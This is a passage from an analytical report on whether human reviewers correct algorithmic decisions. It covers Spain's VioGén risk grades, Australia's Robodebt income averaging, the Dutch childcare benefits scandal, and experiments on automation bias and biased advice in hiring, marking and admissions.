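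An officer who disagrees with a grade may raise it but not lower it, so officers cannot override the software to withdraw protection. A later assessment can still produce a lower grade. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in its 2022 external audit of VioGén that officers kept the automatic grade about 95% of the time. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré gave the same figure in their 2024 *New York Times* article, "An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her." Because officers cannot lower a grade, the remaining 5% or so must be increases.

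The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how often officers think a grade is too high. An officer who thought so could lower the grade only by answering the questions differently, and, as in Poland, no override would be recorded. Raising a grade also commits a police station to more patrols, so a busy station has a reason not to raise it.

Satariano and Toll Pifarré describe Lobna Hemid, who in 2022 reported her husband for beating her. VioGén graded her risk as low, and the officer accepted the grade. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. They report that since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low grade.

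The 55 deaths alone do not show whether the grades were better than guesses, because that depends on how many women received each grade. If 85% of all assessed women had one of the two lowest grades, and 56% of the killings came from that group, women with higher grades would have been killed at about four and a half times the rate of the others, despite their extra protection. The grades could then be useful for deciding where to send patrols and still be low for most of the women who were later killed. An officer's private information would be most valuable for those women, but the number of deaths does not show whether the officers had any.

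The ministry introduced VioGén 2 in January 2025 and abolished the negligible grade, so every woman is now initially rated at least low. This gives more women some police follow-up without relying on officers to override the software. Override rates from before and after the change are hard to compare, because officers no longer need to raise anyone from negligible to low.

### What a low override rate can mean

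Let $w$ be the share of recommendations that reviewers believe are wrong, and $c$ the chance that they change a recommendation when they believe this. The override rate is

$$r = wc.$$

Reviewers who change 0.6% of recommendations could be doubting 1% of them and changing 60% of those, or doubting 30% and changing only 2% of those. In the first case staff nearly always agree with the software, while in the second they often disagree but usually leave the recommendation unchanged.

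A 2019 survey gives a rough estimate of $c$ for Poland. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one employee in each of 190 job centres what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Nine per cent never corrected it, 24% mostly did not, 9% did so half the time, 40% mostly did, and 18% always did. If "mostly" means three times in four, these employees corrected a little under 60% of the profiles they doubted. Since employees overrode fewer than 4% of all profiles, they would have doubted fewer than about 7%.

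That is surprisingly low for a tool that staff disliked. Staff may have exaggerated how often they made corrections, and the survey came five years after the launch, when $c$ was probably lower. Steering could also explain it, because a counsellor who has already chosen the answers to fit the person has less reason to doubt the result.

The software's accuracy is a poor explanation for why counsellors accepted 99.4% of its results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues examined its design and found unreliable data, a misapplied statistical model and a formula that the designers had adjusted to roughly match a split chosen in advance. The ministry had wanted about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. We can't tell from this how many people got the wrong profile, and perhaps nobody could, because a profile was partly a decision about who deserved scarce help.

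Counsellors did know some things that the form could not capture, such as homelessness and criminal records. But in a four-minute interview, they may not have learned much else. Automation bias is the wrong name for accepting a profile when nobody had time to collect the facts that might contradict it.

Some Polish counsellors may well have trusted the software too much, but the interviews offer stronger evidence for other explanations, namely workload, fear of consequences and workarounds. *From satisficing to artificing*, an interview study of front-line officials who use similar tools, found that most combined the tool with their own judgement and that deference was rare. Officials may be reluctant to admit deference, but an official who thinks about every case can still agree with the software in 95% of them.

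An agency could find out more with data that most agencies don't collect.

| Possible cause of a low rate | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The recommendations are good | Reassess a random sample thoroughly, without showing the assessor the recommendation |
| Reviewers have no private information | Give a random sample of cases a longer interview and see whether new facts change the answer |
| Overriding is costly | Drop the written justification for a random half of reviewers and see whether overrides rise |
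| Reviewers steer the answers | Look for answers changed after a result appears, and for scores bunched just past a cut-off |
| Automation bias | Give reviewers practice files with a wrong recommendation and clear evidence against it, and no penalty for disagreeing |

The agency could also have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the recommendation, as Allegheny's call workers did. It could then measure $w$ and $c$ separately, although a reviewer who expects to have to defend a disagreement might start guessing what the software will recommend.

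In Spain, the most useful test would be whether raising a woman's grade protects her. Where a police station assigns cases by rota, researchers could compare officers who often raise grades with colleagues who seldom do, much as Angelova and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges. If women assessed by the first group suffered less violence afterwards, keeping the automatic grade 95% of the time would be too often. Comparing women whose grades officers raised with everyone else would mislead, because officers presumably raise the grades of women in greater danger.

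## Benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Polish counsellors seldom changed a profile, but every unemployed person met someone who could. From 2016, Australia's government demanded welfare repayments through a process, which became known as Robodebt, designed to involve officials as little as possible. In the Netherlands, officials did look at the files of parents whom software had marked as high-risk, but the tax authority still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of childcare benefit fraud. A lack of human review caused only some of the harm in each scandal.

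### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and higher earnings reduce that fortnight's benefit. The tax office's records contain only what an employer paid someone over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Under Robodebt, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes, the Department of Human Services divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income a person had reported for any fortnight, the department invited them to explain the difference. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

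Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefit from January to June and correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 in the financial year. The department divides this total by the 26 fortnights in the year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she had no job.

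If $C$ is the set of fortnights in which she claimed, $d_t$ the income she declared for fortnight $t$, $\bar{e}$ the average, and $r(e)$ the amount by which an income of $e$ reduces the benefit, the debt is

$$\sum_{t \in C} \left[ r(\bar{e}) - r(d_t) \right].$$

A correct calculation would use her actual income in each fortnight instead of $\bar{e}$, and would show that she owes nothing. Suppose, under simplified benefit rules, that she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100. An income of A$1,000 then reduces her benefit by A$450, and 13 such fortnights make a false debt of A$5,850. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which brings the total to A$6,435.

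Averaging could also understate a real debt. Someone who hid earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefit for half the year, and neither worked nor claimed in the other half, would have average earnings of A$500 a fortnight. Under the same rules, the calculated debt would be A$2,600 instead of A$5,850. The method was reliable only for people who earned a steady amount throughout the period their employer had named. If the woman's employer had given exact dates, the software would have spread her pay over July to December and found no debt.

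### The checks that officials used to make

The government had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt. A mismatch was then only a reason to open a file, according to the overview of Catherine Holmes's public inquiry into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Each year, compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to give more detailed payment information. Officers sometimes used averages, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement that the figure was accurate.

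In the example, an officer would have started with the same misleading figure of A$26,000 as the software. The old checks worked because the officer had to find out when the woman had earned the money, and had the time and legal powers to do so. Officials here did not need private information in advance, as long as getting it was part of their job.

Robodebt left this work to claimants. They knew when they had lost their jobs, but they had to prove it, sometimes for periods five years earlier, and they could not compel former employers to respond. Some employers had gone out of business. The department's own website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. The staff who set up the system deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

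An honest response could lead to a false debt. The website showed an employer's name and a total, and some people confirmed the total because it was right for the year, though nobody had warned them that the department would then average it.

Claimants could send evidence but could not reject a debt, so they were not reviewers. If they did nothing, the debt took effect. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Some of the others presumably didn't because its letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system.

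The expected savings depended on doing without officers. The government planned 866,857 reviews for just the first three financial years covered. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, these would have taken more than 43 years. In late 2016, the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

### What a careful reviewer could have changed

Robodebt did not use machine learning. Its central step was a division anyone could do by hand, and an official who followed the same rule would have reached the same wrong answer. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, which quotes a lawyer calling the scheme "not technically an AI system", sums up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." The department had already tried something close to that in 2015, when it ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office figure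 to raise a debt when a person did not respond. After the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and the averaging continued.

Calculating debts from averaged income alone was unlawful because the Social Security Act bases each fortnight's benefit on the income of that fortnight, which an average can't establish. Government lawyers raised this problem in 2014. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would not change how it assessed income. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

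Long before that, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had reviewed debts diligently. When claimants appealed, they set aside a number of debts because averaging alone did not prove them. The department disagreed but did not appeal. It complied with the tribunal's order in each case and continued to average other people's income, which was easier to get away with because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department used other evidence to recalculate it as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging.

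So a reviewer could correct one debt while the unlawful method kept producing others, and correcting the debts of people who complained may even have helped keep the method in use. Hotline staff in Allegheny County also made up for a fault one case at a time, but they did not know about it, whereas the Australian department had received repeated warnings.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme, and did so in 2017. Officials withheld the 2014 legal advice, then gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues in the welfare policy department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people the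 royal commission had referred to it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which would require an official to approve every automated decision. The closest recommendation is that staff should consider a person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. For automated decisions, the commission wanted a clear route to a review, explanations in plain language, and published rules that independent experts could check. It also wanted managers to consult frontline staff when designing new programmes. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms and proposals that followed protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such failures. Carney is a former member of the tribunal, and his published criticism of averaging influenced one of its decisions in 2018.

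Still, Robodebt is strong evidence that someone has to establish the facts of each case. The earlier compliance officers looked for the actual income figures that would make averaging unnecessary. Bringing back that kind of review would have prevented most of the unlawful averaging, although at a cost the government was trying to avoid. Asking an official to sign off each averaged debt would have achieved far less.

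In 2020, the government agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, some of whom had been overpaid and did owe money, and wrote off A$1.751 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants in a class action shared about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. The new compensation covers about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

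### High-risk files without reasons

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so some parents have to repay money even when nothing has gone wrong. The tax authority runs the scheme and in 2013 began using software called the risk classification model to look for inaccurate claims.

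Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored applications and renewals, and adjusted its own method as it processed more cases. Officials then investigated the claims with high scores. The model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. The tax authority suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family. The suspension took effect before an official could reject it, so it was not a recommendation.

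The officials could not see what information had produced a score. They could not tell whether a file was rated high-risk because of an implausible income or a foreign nationality, so they had no way to catch an error in the score. They could only search the file for something wrong, and might easily have mistaken a missing signature for the reason it was selected. When parents asked what was false or missing, the authority often refused to tell them.

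Showing officials the reasons would have helped, but careful review of each file could still have left the discrimination in place. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch citizens and 1,000 non-citizens apply, and that 10% of each group have made a small mistake. The model selects 100 citizens and 300 non-citizens for review, choosing at random within each group. Officials who review every file perfectly will find about 10 mistakes among the citizens and 30 among the non-citizens. Each finding is correct, but non-citizens are three times as likely to face the consequences. Officials could not see this disparity by looking at a single file.

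The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the system as a whole. In its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"), it concluded that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners' entitlement depends on whether they are living in the country lawfully, but the regulator found that the tax authority could have used less intrusive data. In 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not used to select applicants for extra checks. The head of the benefits department did not concede until April 2019 that the authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that the regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million.

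### The cost of a small mistake

The model influenced which families officials investigated, but the law and the tax authority's recovery policy largely determined what happened to those families. The authority interpreted the law so strictly that a family could lose the whole benefit because of a missing signature or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share.

Suppose a low-income family has a childcare bill of €15,000. The state pays 96% of it, or €14,400, and the parents owe the remaining €600 but pay only €500. If the authority recalculated the benefit as 96% of what the nursery received, it would reclaim €96. Under the all-or-nothing approach, it could reclaim the full €14,400. The policy therefore demanded the most from the families least able to pay, because they had received the largest benefits. A high-income family with the same bill and shortfall would have to repay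 about €5,000.

The officials who reviewed the files sometimes made matters worse. They could label parents fraudsters however minor the error. If these parents also had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. That barred them from repaying in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud-detection methods, which gave it a reason to pursue families whether or not the accusations were right.

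Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families officials investigated, but a family with a missing signature would still have faced the same demand. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority also used nationality in a discriminatory way outside the model, in its work against organised fraud, where staff looked up applicants' nationalities themselves. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair.

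Some of the harm might have been avoided if officials had been able to treat small mistakes as small. In the invented example, an official could easily have established that the parents were €100 short, but would also have needed the authority to adjust the demand in their case, and the tax authority's policy left little or no room for that. Removing nationality from the model and changing the recovery rules would have protected families without relying on an official to notice anything. The Dutch affair therefore offers stronger support than Robodebt for fixing a system before anyone reviews its output, because careful fact-finding alone would not have changed which families were selected or how much they were told to repay.

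By mid-2021, about 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, and the Dutch government had resigned over the affair that January. The affair was still recent when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested how 1,345 Dutch civil servants responded to advice from an algorithm, and they suspected that the affair had influenced the results.

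### The caseworker's final say in a Dutch city today

Several Dutch cities now publish algorithm registers, which list the software they use and the safeguards around it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies one such register without naming the city. The register lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine, meaning that people have written the law's conditions into the software as explicit rules. Like Robodebt, it does not learn from data, but legal experts have checked its rules.

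According to the register, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The register doesn't cover how much time caseworkers have or how difficult it is to disagree with Avola. A participant from a civil society group pointed out that caseworkers might have to explain in writing why they departed from its recommendation, and that quality-control staff might check whether they were right to do so. A similar requirement in Polish job centres seems to have discouraged overrides.

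De Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which Avola recommends refusing an eligible applicant because government records are out of date. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, perhaps because a tool that just applies the law seems unlikely to be wrong. But even perfectly coded law gives the wrong result if the facts are wrong, and the caseworker may be the only person who can ask the applicant whether the records are up to date.

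Nobody knows how often this happens with Avola. The study's eight participants worked in algorithm governance, product management, ombudsman's offices and civil society groups. None was a frontline caseworker, so the study offers no evidence that caseworkers defer to the tool. The city doesn't have the figures to settle the question either. In its own assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights, it says that errors occur but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

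Complaints would be one way to find out, but the city sends each one to the caseworker responsible for the case, and de Troya and colleagues found no sign that anyone analyses them together. If one badly written rule wrongly denied benefits to 200 people, the city might receive 200 complaints and correct each decision without correcting the rule.

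## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased advice

The wrong scores in Allegheny County were accidental, and researchers had to work out afterwards what the hotline's software should have shown. In an experiment, researchers can give people bad advice on purpose, usually about invented cases, and isolate its effect by choosing at random who gets it. Often they also know the right answer, which nobody knows for a family that the hotline decided not to visit.

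A reviewer in an invented case knows only what the researchers wrote down, and the software usually has the same facts. The reviewer can't learn from a phone call, for example, that a violent man has moved out. Most of these experiments can therefore test whether people catch errors and treat groups alike, but they provide little evidence about local adjustment. Someone who does badly in them might still be a useful reviewer in an office where they can ask questions.

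### Advice from a machine or from a colleague

Many accounts of automation bias assume that people trust machines more than they trust each other. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this by giving all participants the same advice and changing only its stated source. Their task was inspired by the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

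Their participants played members of a Dutch school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Parents and other volunteers sit on real Dutch boards, so ordinary citizens could plausibly make this decision. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, half read that consultants had, and all read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to follow the score or the evaluation. The table shows how many followed the score and dropped that teacher.

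| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the two sources alike, but the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants ($p = 0.006$). The civil servants answered only weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and a third of them mentioned the affair when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed a smaller difference, 6.9% against 8.8%, which could be chance. This is consistent with the affair having caused the distrust, but the group had only 498 people, too few to settle the question.

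The Dutch studies show that calling the source an algorithm was not enough to make people defer to it, but they don't show that participants were good at catching errors. The teachers were invented, so nobody could say which of them deserved to lose their jobs. If the score really was 95% accurate and the personnel officer's paragraph was less accurate, the large majority who followed the paragraph may have made the worse choice. Skitka's students, by contrast, knew that their gauges were always right, so following a false instruction was clearly a mistake.

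In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an AI system had. Half of the teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, because the pupil had four answers right and deserved an 8. The rest saw one that was too lenient, because the pupil had one answer right and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the mark the pupil deserved.

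| Mark on the page | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for work worth 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 for work worth 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully if they thought it came from AI. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, it was 0.30 points, or 22% ($p = 0.003$). The researchers detected no difference for lenient marks, although that estimate is imprecise.

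The label had a small effect compared with the error the teachers left uncorrected under either label. The suggested mark was three points off. The teachers' own marks were still off by about half of that when the suggestion was too harsh, and by more than half when it was too lenient, even though a checklist on the page gave them the answer. The suggestion probably pulled their judgement towards it whoever had given it. But no group marked the same work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may just reflect how Greek teachers mark.

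The researchers attribute the label effect to teachers crediting the harsh AI with more ability and responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had marked the work, so some teachers may have been justifying a mark they had already given.

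Teachers could comment at the end of the experiment, and three quarters of the reservations they expressed were about AI's inability to take account of a pupil's circumstances. They mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home, and one asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. A teacher who raises that girl's mark is making a local adjustment, whether or not the school would allow it. Teachers in the experiment were given no such facts about the pupil, and any mark above the fair one counted as an error.

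### Advice that favours one group

In their second study, of 904 citizens, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence by varying the name of the teacher with the score of 4. Half of the participants saw the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a typical Dutch name.

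That is about 47 people against 35. The difference is significant on the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance ($p = 0.042$) but not on the usual two-sided test ($p = 0.083$). Most of it came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, for whom the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%. For those who thought an algorithm had produced it, they were 11.6% and 10.6%. The contrast between the two sources could be due to chance, but there is no sign that believing the score came from an algorithm made the prejudice worse.

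The civil servants did the opposite, following the score against El Amrani 5.0% of the time and against the teacher with a Dutch name 8.3% of the time ($p = 0.020$). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the benefits affair had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with links to the government. Selective adherence therefore appeared in one of the two tests, and only weakly.

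The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment closer to real working conditions. It tested whether human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

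The "applicants" were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay after it had tripled in value. Each professional then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

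The researchers gave 460 professionals no advice. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 got advice from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The professionals could see how much weight their system gave each characteristic, and those with the generic one read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

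The overseers followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Someone could reach 55% by following the advice in one case out of ten and tossing a coin in the rest. Most would have earned more by always following whichever system they had. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that publicised the project, reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

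Even so, the advice changed whom the professionals picked. Without it, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against both women and Italians. A reviewer who ignores most advice can still pass on some of its bias, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the warning stopped this.

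Gaudeul and colleagues had also asked the professionals beforehand what kind of applicant they preferred. Those preferences affected choices in every group, so people overrode fair advice partly to suit their own tastes. They also followed the generic system more often when its advice matched their preferences. The results suggest that they were simply choosing the applicants they preferred, rather than selectively adhering to advice, because preferences influenced choices as much without advice as with either system.

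Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager who prefers to hire men picks the male candidate 55% of the time, and one who prefers to hire women picks him 45% of the time. Advice that favors men raises both figures by five points, to 60% and 50%. The first manager now agrees with the advice more often than the second, but only because the first already preferred men. Selective adherence would mean that the advice moved the first manager more than the second. On this evidence, the reviewer's bias and the system's bias add up, so making the system fair removes only the system's bias.

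HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a different experiment, which found far more deference to biased advice. Participants chose among résumés from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the advice was severely biased, they picked the applicants it favoured about 90% of the time.

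The equal qualifications may explain much of the gap between 90% and 55%. When two applicants are equally qualified, a reviewer has no reason to reject a recommendation of either one, and the bias only becomes visible across many choices. Dutch benefit officials had the same difficulty with their files. The professionals in Italy and Germany had money at stake and were comparing people who differed in income, education and interview scores, so they had other information to use.

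### Changing advice without new facts

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, region and family background. They also received a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose predictions that were almost identical across the two sources, and participants had no information that the model lacked. Some participants had to submit the prediction unchanged, and others could adjust it first.

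Those who could change the prediction did so 63% of the time. Their final predictions missed the student's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly worse than the 17.4 for the unchanged predictions ($p = 0.04$).

A little algebra shows why this is likely to happen. Let $e$ be the error in a recommendation and $a$ the reviewer's change to it. The average squared error after review is

$$E[(e+a)^2] = E[e^2] + E[a^2] + 2E[ea].$$

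If the changes have nothing to do with the errors, the last term is zero and review makes things worse by $E[a^2]$. Review helps only if the changes run against the errors strongly enough that

$$E[ea] < -\tfrac{1}{2}E[a^2].$$

A reviewer's hunch therefore has to be useful enough to outweigh the noise that comes with it. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, random changes of the size the participants made would have pushed the average miss to nearly 19 percentiles. Their changes seem to have been better than random, but not good enough to be worth making.

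Sele and Chugunova also found that people intervened less when the advice was worst. They changed 60% of the predictions that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and the changes they made to the worst predictions were smaller. They conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake". That seems a little harsh. A prediction was far off when a student had done much better or worse than the nine facts suggested, and nothing on the screen showed which students those were, so leaving such a prediction alone was hardly automation bias. A teacher who knew the students might have done better.

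The option to change predictions did make participants more willing to use the model. When they chose whether their predictions would come from the model or from a person, 66% chose the model if they could not alter the result, and 73% did if they could. The extra use did not improve accuracy, because the two sources were equally good in this experiment. Where a model is much better than people, an agency might accept corrections that make predictions slightly worse if the option to correct persuades its staff to use the model.

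People catch errors when the evidence is on the screen, but mostly obvious ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Allegheny's hotline staff were also better at correcting for scores that visibly clashed with the file.

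### Admissions officers who knew more than the software

In a recent experiment during the 2021–22 admissions season, officers making real decisions at a selective American university read 19,545 applications. Software had given each one a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the university was to admit the applicant. The software had learned from earlier applications, including essays and school grades, but it lacked the recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that the officers had. The officers used the score mainly to decide what to read first, and the software did not admit or reject anyone automatically.

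Giving some applicants falsely low scores would have been unethical, so Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models in the same way but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the applicants (14,305 people). For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, so some applicants appeared with the higher of their two scores and others with the lower.

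The university admitted about 4.4% of applicants displayed with the higher score and 4.0% of those displayed with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance ($p = 0.21$). Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but this doesn't prove that officers were following it, because strong applicants get high scores and good letters and would mostly have been admitted anyway.

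Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. The data are less decisive because so few applicants get in. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, and a rise of 1.1 points would improve a 4% chance of admission by roughly a quarter. The researchers also found no benefit from the higher score among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best prospects.

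The officers may have used the letters and reports to correct a misleading score, or they may have barely looked at the score. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show whether the officers admitted the right people, because there is no agreed standard for who should be admitted. It does show that arbitrary differences between two reasonable models mostly did not affect applicants' outcomes. Unlike counsellors in Polish job centres, who had five-minute interviews, the officers had whole applications to read.

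### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making reviewers commit to a view before they see a recommendation may reduce its influence on them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, using a design based on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there see the rating first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it labels high-risk reoffend.

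In the experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements that all pointed the same way. They rated the chance of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group saw the AI's answer before judging, and the other judged first.

| Share of participants judging correctly | Judged before seeing the advice | Judged after seeing the advice |
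|---|---|---|
| The case where the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

Judging the cases before seeing the advice protected people from bad advice, but they also lost the help of good advice. If a participant's answers to the two correctly advised cases were independent, the figures imply that people got about 62% of all the cases right before seeing any advice and 65% after. The AI alone was right in two thirds of them.

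The people who judged first then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, as a real reviewer could. In the case where the AI was wrong, 49 of the 74 were right at first, but only 32 (43%) were right after seeing the advice. In the group that saw the advice first, 34% were right, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the AI's wrong answer. Most of those who missed the right answer chose "medium", so the bad advice made them doubtful more often than it convinced them.

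In a larger follow-up with 260 people and nine cases, wrong advice again influenced people's judgments. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's answer put the chance of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for those who had. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people forecast whether defendants would miss court or be arrested. People were most accurate when they made one forecast before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. There is therefore some support for having reviewers decide first, but it can't be relied on to improve the final decision. It also requires someone to work through every case unaided, which gives up much of the time the software was meant to save.

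An agency could instead pay reviewers for accuracy or change what they must do when they reject the AI's advice. Beck and colleagues tested both. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's made fewer rejections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy barely changed (68% with the requirement, 66% without). The written justifications in Polish job centres may similarly have discouraged some bad overrides along with the good ones.

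EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer guidance on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. Professionals in the hiring and lending study asked for such guidance, but the experiment did not test it. Some also said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so the guidance would have to specify which should take priority.

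The choice of reviewer may also matter. In the emissions experiment, people who had expressed more scepticism about AI a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. This may not justify recruiting sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and few working systems are that inaccurate. With a much more accurate system, the harm from sceptics rejecting more correct advice could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

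## Clinicians who receive advice from a language model

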